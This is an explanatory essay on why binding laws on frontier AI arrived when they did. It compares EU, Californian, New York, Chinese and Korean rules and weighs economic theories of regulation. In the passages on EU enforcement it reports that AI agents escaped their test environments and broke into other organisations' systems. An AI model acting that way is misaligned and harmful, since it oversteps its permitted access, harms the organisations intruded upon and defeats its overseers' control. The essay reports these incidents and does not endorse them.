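# What explains the timing of binding legal rules on frontier AI

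## What counts as a binding rule on frontier AI, and when did each one begin?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Familiar examples are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Such models cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, which few companies can afford. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number in the United States at five to ten. Since 2023, China, the European Union, South Korea and several US states have placed legal duties on some or all of these companies, but the US Congress has not. According to the lawyer Jonathan Tam, federal safeguards were still largely voluntary in late November 2026, and the bills that would change this had not yet become law.

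A model that led the field in 2023 no longer does by 2026, so legislators need a measurable stand-in for "most capable". Most have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's basic duties start at 10^23 FLOP and its heavier ones at 10^25, while California's threshold is 10^26. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS cited estimates from May 2026 that put three models above California's threshold and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Lowering a law's threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore increase the number of companies it covers from two to a dozen.

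### What makes a rule binding

A binding rule is a legal duty that a court or public authority can enforce against a developer. It can come from a statute, an agency regulation issued under a statute, or a court judgment. A voluntary commitment is a promise that nobody can legally enforce. Two examples are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which twenty AI companies signed in Seoul in May 2024, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in 2026.

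A developer's own commitments can become legally binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. A company that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The state's attorney general can sue over violations. Similarly, under EU law, if a developer under scrutiny offers to reduce a risk, the European Commission, the EU's executive, may make the offer binding.

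A legal duty can also have very little enforcement behind it. SB 53 separates a "frontier developer", which has trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations, from a "large frontier developer", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Both must report serious incidents and publish a transparency report when they release a model, but the clause on civil penalties covers only large frontier developers.

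Federal law can also displace state law, which is called preemption. If Congress passes a statute that covers the same ground and overrides the states, the state rules stop applying to that extent, whatever their own text provides. SB 53 expressly acknowledges this. It also overrides any rule that California's cities and counties have adopted since 1 January 2025 on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk. A study of timing therefore needs to record when binding rules end as well as when they begin, and the United States has already had one that ended.

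### Rules on developing models and rules on using them

Some AI laws bind the company that trains a model, while others bind the employer, bank or hospital that uses one. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate the difference with two American bills that never became law: California's SB 1047 of 2024, which focused on the model, and Texas's HB 1709 of 2025, which focused on its uses. Only laws that bind the developer count as rules on frontier AI here, though a rule on use can burden developers indirectly by making their customers cautious.

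Confusing rules on high-risk uses of AI with rules on the developers of general-purpose models produces wrong dates. The EU's AI Act contains both, and in the summer of 2026 the EU postponed the first kind and began enforcing the second. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2026), was published in the EU's official journal on 24 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. On 2 August, enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models began on schedule, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

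Ball and Ramakrishnan would prefer that legislators regulate the large companies at the frontier rather than models or uses. Their main complaint about compute thresholds is that compute has become a poor guide to capability. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, and it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. SB 53 falls between these approaches by using both compute and revenue tests, so it starts to apply to different companies at different times. A developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in 2027, a year after the law took effect.

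### Four dates for one law

There are at least four defensible dates for when the EU began to regulate frontier AI: when someone proposed the rule, when legislators enacted it, when it entered into force, and when an authority first enforced it.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. That draft had no chapter on general-purpose models. Negotiators added one later, and CSIS describes the EU in 2023 as scrambling to adapt the Act to generative AI. The Act's rules on frontier AI were therefore proposed later than the Act itself.

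The date of enactment is clearer. Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council (2024) is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Almost nothing changed for model developers that day, because the Act applies in stages. Under the European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the chapter on general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, except for the article that allows the Commission to fine those models' providers, which was set to apply a year later.

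During that year, developers of the most advanced models had to notify the Commission about them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, could hold what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues but could not yet punish anyone. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, under a transitional clause in the consolidated text that Eduverse reproduces in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

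The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, require access to a model to test it, order measures to reduce risk, seek the withdrawal of a model and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One batch concerned safety, security and outside testing, and went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

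Whether a letter asking questions counts as enforcement depends on the definition used. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed this to journalists in Lisbon and admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, as ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

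These distinctions change the answer by years. Regulatory lag is the time between a technology's arrival and the first binding rule on it. Measured from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the EU's lag is about 18 months to enactment, 20 to entry into force, 32 to the first duties on model developers and 44 to the first power to fine them. Someone could use accurate dates to argue that Europe moved fast, by citing the first figure, or slowly, by citing the last.

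The choice of start date can even reverse the order of two jurisdictions. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, fifteen months after the EU enacted its AI Act. But SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Goodwin noted in *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), and the attorney general could sue from that date. The European Commission could not fine a model developer until seven months later, so California had a regulator able to collect penalties first, leaving aside any private claims that might have been brought in national courts.

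### The main rules and their dates

The table lists the main rules by the date their duties began or will begin to apply. The three American state laws are similar. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up with the same compute and revenue tests as SB 53, while Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring outside evaluation.

| Rule | Dates | Who is covered | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
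|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, deep synthesis provisions | Issued November 2022; in force 10 January 2023 | Providers, technical supporters and users of services that generate or alter media | Label synthetic content; verify users' identities | No amount of its own; other Chinese laws supply the penalties |
| China, interim measures on generative AI | Issued July 2023; in force 15 August 2023 | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Control content and training data; security assessment and algorithm filing for services able to sway public opinion | Penalties under other laws; suspension of the service |
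| US, Executive Order 14110, reporting duty | Signed 30 October 2023; first reports due January 2024; revoked 20 January 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data); owners of very large computing clusters | Report training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government | None in the order; the Defense Production Act, its legal basis, allows $10,000 or a year in prison |
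| EU, AI Act, general-purpose models | Enacted 13 June 2024; in force 1 August 2024; duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties from 10^25 FLOP or by designation | All: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data. Most advanced: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
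| California, SB 53 | Proposed 7 January 2025; signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only where revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Passed December 2024; in force 22 January 2026 | Companies that develop AI or offer it in products; extra safety duties above a compute threshold | Tell users when they are dealing with AI; manage risks in the largest systems | 30 million won (roughly $20,000), after a grace period of at least a year |
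| New York, RAISE Act | Passed June 2025; signed December 2025; in force 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones, as the governor announced at signing |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Approved 2026; annual audits from 2028 | Frontier developers and the outside evaluators they use | Safety framework; incident reports; independent audit | Unconfirmed |

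China's rules have the earliest date in the table, but they cover services offered to the public rather than frontier models specifically. The 2023 measures exempt a company that develops a model but never offers it to the public in mainland China. The American executive order was the first of these rules to single out developers by a compute threshold of 10^26, and CSIS traces most of the later state thresholds back to it. One president issued the order on his own authority, and the next revoked it the same way on his first day in office, less than fifteen months later.

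The maximum European penalty for a developer with a turnover of $10 billion is $300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

### Publishing a plan and stopping a model

The laws differ in the duties they impose as well as in the size of their fines. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines dangerous capabilities, tests for them and protects its models from theft, but the developer sets the thresholds. If the company follows its plan and reports honestly, the statute gives the attorney general no power to keep a model off the market, even one the attorney general considers reckless to release.

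*Article 93*, on the European Commission's site, allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Article 101*, also on the Commission's site, makes refusal an offence that carries the full 3% fine. Because the power is enforced through fines, a rich company could refuse and pay. The power also applies to the European market, not to the training run. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had used it.

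California's law is lighter than the AI Act but goes further on models that developers use internally. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from those models, normally every three months, whereas the AI Act exempts some research. Bloomberg's sources thought the summer's escapes might still count as a failure of risk assessment under European law. European rules also cover a wider range of incidents, including any serious cybersecurity breach. Most of California's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, so an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers and hurts nobody may well fall outside it.

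This is why the first law and the first strong constraint can have different dates, and probably different causes. A duty to publish a safety plan adds little burden for a leading developer that already publishes one, and according to SB 53's preamble, the major developers had adopted such frameworks voluntarily. A power to stop a model threatens revenue directly, and it has had little success in American states. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, which CSIS counts among the bill's most controversial provisions. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, though his stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan has a shutdown clause.

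One of the strictest constraints on a frontier developer so far came from outside AI law. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Mythos's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities had alarmed officials. No legislature voted on the directive, whereas SB 53 went through months of amendment and imposed duties that industry had already tested, so an explanation that fits SB 53 may not fit the directive at all.

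There are three competing explanations for dates like these. In the elite-interest account, binding rules begin when powerful firms or officeholders gain from them, and are delayed as long as those actors gain from delay. In the functional-need account, they begin when people can no longer handle harm, uncertainty or failed coordination without them. In the third, the timing depends on accidents, scandals, bursts of public attention and elections, which prompt legislators to act when they do.

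## Do rules arrive when the leading firms want them?

The elite-interest account began as an attack on the belief that governments regulate industries to protect the public, a belief close to the functional-need account. George Stigler (1971) argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it mostly works to their benefit. He also contrasted his theory with the view that politics is too jumbled to explain. Anyone who attributes the date of a law to accidents and elections risks adopting that view.

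### How an industry acquires a rule

Governments have a power to coerce that companies lack. According to Stigler, an industry can use that power to get a subsidy, keep new competitors out, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Keeping competitors out is worth more than a subsidy, because new firms enter the industry to share a subsidy. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not approved a new trunk carrier since 1938.

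Voters put up with this because each loses little. Stigler estimated that oil import quotas cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year, but a driver who studied the quotas and campaigned against them would have spent more than they cost him. The oil companies had a lot to gain and could offer politicians the votes and money that parties need. ProMarket (2021), a magazine published by a Chicago research centre named after Stigler, credits this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who explained why small groups organise more easily than large ones.

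One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that every American state placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads were losing freight to trucks and wanted the limits low. Stigler expected states to allow heavier trucks where many farmers owned trucks, where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were good. All three predictions held for four-wheel trucks, though the effect of good roads was weak for six-wheel ones. The limits often favored the railroads over the truckers being regulated, and they also partly reflected the public's interest in preventing road damage.

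In another test, Stigler recorded when each state first licensed eleven occupations, including barbers, doctors and vets. He expected large occupations, and those concentrated in big cities, to organise more easily and be licensed sooner. With all the occupations pooled, having ten percentage points more of an occupation's members in big cities was associated with licensing about a year earlier, while size made no significant difference. When he analysed each occupation separately, only nine of his 22 estimates were statistically significant, and the two factors explained between 1% and 33% of the variation in dates. Stigler admitted that the results were "not robust". His data were also crude, because he used 1930 figures for barbers, though 14 states had licensed them by 1910.

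The vets are the most useful case for AI. They were the only occupation in the sample with one well-defined group of customers, livestock farmers, and states with a lot of livestock licensed them later. Organised groups can delay a rule they oppose as well as speed up one they support.

People now cite Stigler for the idea of regulatory capture, where rules or regulators serve the industry more than the public, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase in his original article. A later essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five weaknesses. That criticism seems right at least about timing, since Stigler's evidence suggests that organised groups can move a law by a few years but leaves most of the timing unexplained.

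### Why politicians don't give an industry everything

In earlier work on electricity, Stigler and Claire Friedland estimated that regulation had no effect on rates in 1912 and had lowered them by about 10% in 1937. If industries simply got the rules they wanted, regulators would instead have set rates as high as a monopolist would. Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) cites these figures and amends Stigler's theory, arguing that politicians balance the industry's interests against those of voters.

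Peltzman wrote a politician's support as M(p, π), where p is the price of the product and π is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises and grows as profit rises. If the price starts at the level that maximizes profit, a small cut costs the industry almost nothing but benefits consumers, so the politician gains support by making it. He keeps cutting until taking another dollar of profit would lose him as much support from the industry as it wins from consumers. The industry can still gain, but it never gets the full profit of a monopoly.

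The model has two implications for timing, and they conflict for frontier AI. Politicians gain more from regulating an industry when demand is growing or costs are falling, because there is more to distribute. Peltzman noticed that new regulation had often come to industries at such times, including electricity and telephones in the early twentieth century, airlines and trucking in the 1930s and 1940s, and cars and drugs in the 1960s. He thought the pattern suggestive and called for a proper test. By this reasoning, frontier AI would be an early target. But frontier AI also has only a few competing firms, and Peltzman expected politicians to gain less from regulating such industries, because their prices already lie between monopoly and competitive levels.

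Peltzman was writing about prices and entry, and the laws on frontier AI don't set prices. But his reasoning extends to safety duties if voters care about risk as well as price. When an industry has no safety duties, a politician can introduce one that gives voters something and costs the companies little. Stricter duties cost the companies more and so lose him more support. On this reasoning, the first law would be light enough for the companies to accept. California's SB 53, which requires them to publish a safety plan, fits this well.

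### Keeping rivals out

In the best-known version of the elite-interest account, large companies want regulation because it hurts their smaller competitors more. Much of the cost of complying with a law is fixed. If every developer needs $5 million worth of lawyers, testers and paperwork, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.05% of its revenue, while a company with revenue of $50 million spends 10%. The large company may end up better off than it was without the law.

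This can happen even when a law does some good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two of Peltzman's examples. Established drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a new drug is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the market.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) applies the argument to AI. Dickinson, a law professor, opposes most technology-specific statutes and so has a reason to emphasise the danger, but the route he describes is plausible. Legislators don't understand the technology, so they ask the companies that do. The companies recommend their own internal practices as the standard, and competitors that work differently or have less money struggle to meet it. This can happen without corruption. SB 53 fits the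 first half of this account very well, since it makes a practice of the leading developers compulsory.

It fits the second half badly. Because of the law's revenue test, most of its duties and all of its civil penalties fall on the companies that could most easily afford to comply. That makes it an unlikely law for OpenAI or Google to have sought if they wanted to burden start-ups. The EU's rules fit that motive better, because their basic duties start at a much lower compute threshold and have no revenue test.

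Stigler noticed that politics tends to favour small firms. When the US government shared out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest got 3.8%. He thought this was because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. An exemption for small AI developers is therefore compatible with his general theory, but it weakens the barrier-to-entry argument.

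The exemption may not last if it depends on compute alone. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warns that a fixed threshold which covers only the frontier today will cover smaller firms later, as ordinary models catch up. Even so, he doubts that large technology companies lobby for such barriers, because in his view they have done so remarkably little in recent decades and have preferred to exploit existing rules. He worries more that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies might use an AI regulator to protect themselves from competition, as the railroads used their regulator in the 1930s. But the rules these groups would most want, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check an AI's work, govern the use of AI rather than its development, so their lobbying may explain little about when governments regulate frontier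 developers.

### Three ways interests could set a date

The elite-interest account can explain when a law passes only if somebody's interests or power changed beforehand. If AI companies had always opposed a law, something else would have to explain why it passed in 2025 and not in 2023 or 2030. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, raised a similar question about capture when he asked why an industry strong enough to take over a regulator would have let the legislature create one.

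The simplest possible explanation is that companies block rules for as long as delay is profitable. A law then passes when the companies become less powerful or when legislators weaken the bill enough for the companies to accept it. If so, laws should come later and be weaker as the industry gets richer. The amendments that cut SB 53's maximum penalty seem to fit this explanation, as does the veto of the stricter SB 1047, although Governor Newsom gave a different reason for the veto.

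Companies that opposed rules can also come to support them, for example to shut out competitors or to limit their own liability. Ball proposes a law that would protect developers from lawsuits over what customers do with their models if the developers choose to undergo private certification. Developers should want this protection more when they expect more such lawsuits, so laws of this kind should follow a rise in litigation.

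Firms may also want a federal law because state laws conflict. A company that sells in fifty states may prefer one federal law to fifty different ones, even if it would rather have none. DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, applied this to climate change. They cite earlier scholars who argued that car makers and the soft coal industry had sought the first significant federal air pollution laws because inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws threatened them. By 2007 states were regulating greenhouse gases, and industry was again asking for a uniform federal law that would override state rules. Environmentalists also wanted federal action because they found the state measures inadequate. With both sides seeking a federal law, DeShazo and Freeman expected US climate legislation with a cap-and-trade scheme soon.

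Seventeen years later, Barsa and Dana (2024), in *Major Questions Doctrine's Upside*, described federal climate regulation as still resting largely on statutes that Congress passed before many people saw climate change as an existential problem. They blame political polarisation and the structure of the federal government. This is a serious problem for the view that Congress will regulate AI as soon as the companies tire of state laws. Companies' demand for a federal law may be necessary, but it wasn't enough in the case of climate.

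Officeholders' own interests can lead them to pass a law at a time the companies wouldn't have chosen. The clearest example is Dickinson's account of California's 2018 privacy law. A property developer was funding a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators feared that voters would approve it and leave them with a law they couldn't amend, so they quickly passed their own. Industry groups stopped trying to block the bill and lobbied to soften it. They influenced what the law required, but the threat of the initiative determined when it passed. If AI laws come about this way, their dates should cluster around elections, ballot deadlines and disputes over which level of government is in charge.

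Posner argues that the two main American parties face little new competition, so their leaders have some freedom to enact what they personally think is good for the public. It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a politician is using this freedom or protecting an insecure position.

### Callander's race

*Regulating AI*, a short chapter by the Stanford political economist Callander (2025), applies these ideas most directly to the timing of AI law. It describes regulation as a race between policymakers learning about a technology and an industry gaining the power to stop them.

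The race starts because nobody knows what the right rules are. Callander thinks laboratories can reveal only a little about a technology's harms, especially its effects on society, so governments can't rely on laboratory results to set the rules before companies start selling it. In his account, policymakers have to learn by watching people use the technology, which requires companies to grow.

As firms grow, they gain political power, partly through money. Callander gives the example of the crypto industry, which used the huge valuations of its largest firms to become the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. An industry's power also depends on how many voters work in it or for its suppliers, how much the public sympathises with it and whether its supporters live in electorally important places. By the time policymakers know which rules they want, the industry may be strong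 enough to block them. Earlier economists had asked whether a government could learn about a harm in time to prevent it, whereas Callander asks whether the government will still have the power to act once it has learned.

The first companies to enter the market are also the first to lobby, and they can hold back competitors with a better approach by pushing for standards that suit their own technology. Later companies therefore have an incentive to copy the leaders, and the whole industry may get stuck with whichever approach came first.

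The argument implies that a strong law will usually have to be passed early. Suppose the industry becomes too powerful to regulate against its will after three years, but policymakers need five years to learn what a good law would contain. If they pass a strong law in the first three years, they have to guess at what to put in it, and by the time they know, the companies can weaken it. Legislators could pass a law that was both strong and well informed only if they learned what it should contain before the industry became that powerful.

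The EU and California seem to illustrate the two outcomes. The EU legislated first, when it knew less about the technology, and its law is stronger than California's, which followed only fifteen months later. But many of the same companies were involved in both, and they can't have grown enough in that time to explain such a large difference. Callander's list of the sources of power suggests a better explanation. The leading developers employ far more voters in California than in Europe, so they may have been weaker in Brussels from the beginning.

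Callander offers no data and no way of measuring when an industry has become too strong. Without such a measure, it's easy to look back at any strong law and call it early. His own example of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also fits his argument poorly. Congress created the agency after the financial industry's malpractice in the 2000s, and Callander wishes it had existed beforehand. But finance was already rich and well connected when it got this new regulator. Callander lists public sympathy as a source of industry power, and an industry can lose it quickly. A strong law can therefore come late, after a scandal, even if it's unlikely while the industry is popular.

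He suggests two ways for governments to improve their chances. They can give an agency authority over AI before they know what the rules should be, because legislatures find it hard to take powers back from an agency. Or they can keep the sources of political power in separate companies, for instance by stopping the richest firms from also having the most jobs and the most public goodwill. Under the first approach, the regulator would be created before its rules took effect, although people tend to treat the two dates as one.

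### What would count against the account

It would be strong evidence against the elite-interest account if a legislature passed a law that cost the leading developers a lot of money, all of them opposed it and no other organised group stood to gain. The cost matters because companies often complain about laws that barely affect them. Their unity matters because a law that one developer opposes may benefit another. Other groups matter because Stigler never claimed that the regulated industry always wins. He acknowledged that special taxes on whiskey and playing cards hurt the firms that made those products, but called such cases exceptional and said that the same theory could explain them.

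Remarks like that have led people to object that the theory can't be proved wrong. On this theory, a developer that opposes a bill is protecting its profits, one that supports it is trying to shut out competitors, and one that stays quiet is letting others do the lobbying. Someone who reasons like this can explain every law by self-interest but can't predict when the next one will come.

The objection applies to much casual talk about regulatory capture, but a theorist can avoid it by working out a company's interests before looking at what the company supports. Stigler did this when he used farm trucks and railroad distances to predict weight limits. Peltzman made a testable prediction that the Civil Aeronautics Board would make passengers on long flights, which cost less per mile, subsidise passengers on short ones. Data from 1968 fitted this well. By 1974 the board had let short-haul fares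 rise so much that most of the subsidy had disappeared, and Peltzman conceded that his model did not help explain the change.

A similar test for AI would estimate, before a vote, what a bill would cost each developer, given its current safety practices, its revenue and the lawsuits it faces. If this account is right, the developers with the least to lose should drop their opposition first, and bills should start to pass after they do. The order matters because a company that backs a bill while the bill has little chance may be helping it pass, whereas one that backs it a week before the final vote may just be accepting defeat, as the technology industry did with California's privacy law.

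Cases where companies want a law for years and don't get it, as with climate change, should also count against this account, because it got the timing wrong even if it was right about what the companies wanted. Posner concluded in the abstract of *Theories of Economic Regulation* that the economists' theory was promising but needed more work and new kinds of evidence before anyone accepted it. There are so few binding laws on frontier AI that this is still a reasonable view of the theory's use here.

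### Companies that believe the risk is real

A company may support a law because its leaders think their technology is dangerous. This explanation is reasonable, although economists tend to be suspicious of it. Posner reports a suggestion by Ronald Coase that morality constrains people more in politics than in markets, because a person who votes for a policy that exploits others can hardly avoid noticing the exploitation. Coase had voters in mind, but an executive deciding whether to fight a safety bill is in a similar position.

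It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is acting from belief or self-interest. The leading developers wrote safety frameworks before SB 53 required them to. A company would do that if it feared its own models, but also if it hoped to persuade legislators that no stricter law was necessary. Public warnings are ambiguous too. Callander cites his work with Li on companies that know more than the government about the harms of their products. They found that policymakers struggle to get this information from companies that hope to profit from AI, and that more competition makes the problem worse.

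If a developer backs a rule that would hurt it more than its competitors, or keeps backing a rule that has started to delay its own products, its support more likely reflects belief in the rule than self-interest. If the developer withdraws its support once the delays start, self-interest is the more likely explanation. A general call for regulation is weak evidence of either motive, because it doesn't commit the company to any particular bill.

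The two motives can also lead to the same lobbying. The head of a company might sincerely believe that developers should test their models for longer before release, but refuse to do it alone because competitors would overtake her company. She would then want a law that forced all of them to slow down. That law would benefit her company and might benefit everyone else, and we couldn't tell from its date which motive had mattered more to her.

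## Do rules arrive when society needs them?

The functional-need account starts from the problems a rule would solve rather than the people who would profit from it. Its better versions try to explain why companies, customers and courts can no longer deal with a problem at a particular time, without assuming that governments are benevolent.

### Harm to outsiders and hidden information

A company has too little reason to prevent harm to people who neither work for it nor buy from it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) give the example of AI-generated disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. In their model, firms that bear only part of the damage from a risky technology adopt it faster than is best for society. They may also adopt it in the wrong industries first, because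 the industries where it harms the public most aren't always those where it costs the adopting firm most.

Outsiders also find it hard to tell how much harm to expect. A regulator can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it using published science. But Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that companies protect the most advanced AI models with trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements, and that university researchers can't reproduce the largest ones. Governments therefore know mostly what the companies have chosen to tell them.

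In July 2023 Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins, and two colleagues proposed a national register of the largest models. Developers would have to tell the government, in confidence, how they had trained and tested each model and what risks they knew of. Hadfield and her colleagues put the threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the government's knowledge ended there, without claiming that danger began at that point. Because business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, the government could quickly halt a dangerous one by suspending its registration.

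If this argument is right, a government needs to require disclosure before it can judge whether it needs stricter rules. American states have followed that order, since their first laws on frontier AI deal mainly with disclosure. It is less clear how much governments can learn from such laws. Nobody has a scientific understanding of how these models work or which abilities will appear as they grow, as Hadfield also stresses, and a company can't report a danger it hasn't noticed. Companies may also report late or not at all. The European Commission learned of some AI agents' escapes from the press, despite the EU's reporting duties.

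### Why a firm may want a rule it wouldn't follow alone

Competition can stop a company from being careful even when its managers want to be. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to test a new model for three more months or release it now. The table gives their profits in millions of dollars, using invented figures.

| | B tests longer | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests longer** | A earns 80, B earns 80 | A earns 30, B earns 100 |
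| **A releases now** | A earns 100, B earns 30 | A earns 50, B earns 50 |

If B tests longer, A earns 100 by releasing now and 80 by testing longer. If B releases now, A earns 50 by releasing now and 30 by testing longer. A therefore earns more by releasing now in either case, and the same is true for B. Both release now and earn 50 each, although they would have earned 80 each if both had tested longer. They may earn less when both release now because accidents frighten customers away from the whole industry.

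The developers can't solve this by promising to test, because each gains $20 million by breaking the promise. A law can solve it if the expected penalty is above $20 million. If every violation led to a $30 million fine, a hasty developer would earn $70 million against a careful rival and $20 million against a hasty one, so testing would pay better in both cases. Both companies would support this law, though neither would have followed the rule alone. If the regulator caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed $40 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be too small to change either developer's choice in this example.

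The companies' support for a law depends on what they earn when both rush. If accidents hurt only outsiders, two hasty developers might earn 90 each instead of 50, and they would have no reason to ask for a law even though society would need it more. The table also covers only a single decision. Developers that compete over many releases can punish a hasty rival by rushing the next time, which may keep both careful without any law.

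Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that only a government can set a minimum standard for everyone. They accept that industries can coordinate on technical matters, as the railroads did with time zones and track gauges. But they argue that AI companies that regulate themselves risk little beyond their reputations, and that their promises can weaken political support for a binding law. If so, the commitments that companies signed in Seoul in 2024 may have delayed binding rules by making them seem less necessary. Hadfield and Freedman do not measure this effect, and they are promoting their own proposal for governments to license private organisations to check AI models.

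### Coordination without a government

Coordination doesn't always require government enforcement. In earlier work with the political scientist Barry Weingast, Hadfield modelled a seller who deals with two buyers and can cut costs at the expense of either. Only a boycott by both buyers will deter him, and joining one is costly. The buyers may also disagree about what counts as cheating, and neither knows how the other will judge a particular case.

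An institution that publishes a common way of classifying conduct can solve the problem without police, because both buyers then know when to boycott the seller. Each joins in even when the seller cheated only the other, because a buyer who stayed out would signal that the arrangement no longer worked, and the seller could then cheat them both. For this to last, each buyer has to expect future benefits from the system, so its rules must be general, stable and open to new kinds of complaint. Hadfield and Weingast cite medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California as places that kept a legal order without a central enforcer.

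By the same logic, a published safety standard for frontier AI could work without a regulator if enough business customers refused to buy from developers who broke it. It would fail if customers couldn't detect violations, or if the harm fell on other people and the customers didn't care. A binding rule would become necessary only then. But Hadfield and Weingast were explaining what keeps a legal order going and deliberately left open how one begins, so their model can't predict when a binding rule will arrive.

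### When lawsuits stop working

People can sue a company that harms them, so anyone who says society needed regulation has to explain why lawsuits weren't enough. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, working paper 2001, journal article 2003) offers an explanation based on the United States between 1887 and 1917. Americans had mostly relied on courts to deal with industrial accidents, unfair railroad pricing and unsafe food, but in those thirty years state and federal agencies took over much of the work.

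The economists' explanation is that large companies had learned to defeat the courts. Some bribed judges and juries or intimidated witnesses. Others hired better lawyers and delayed cases for years. Historians whom Glaeser and Shleifer cite estimate that families of workers killed in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and that around 40% received nothing.

A simple example shows why company size matters. Suppose precautions cost a company $20 million. Without them, it will certainly cause an accident and must then either pay $100 million in damages or spend $150 million on defeating the lawsuit. Precautions are the cheapest option, so the company takes them. Now suppose the company grows tenfold. Precautions cost $200 million and damages are $1 billion, but defeating the lawsuit still costs $150 million. The company saves $50 million by skipping the precautions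 and fighting the lawsuit.

That explains why the court fails, but not why a regulator would do better. If an inspector were as cheap to defeat as a judge, this company would spend the $150 million on defeating the inspector instead. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that when judges and inspectors are both this cheap to defeat, a government does best to have no rule.

Regulation helps mid-sized companies behave better. Suppose the company has grown only fivefold, so that precautions cost $100 million, and that without them it has a one-in-two chance of an accident. If an accident happens, it can spend $150 million fighting the lawsuit. The expected cost of going without precautions is therefore $75 million, which is less than the cost of taking them, so the company skips them.

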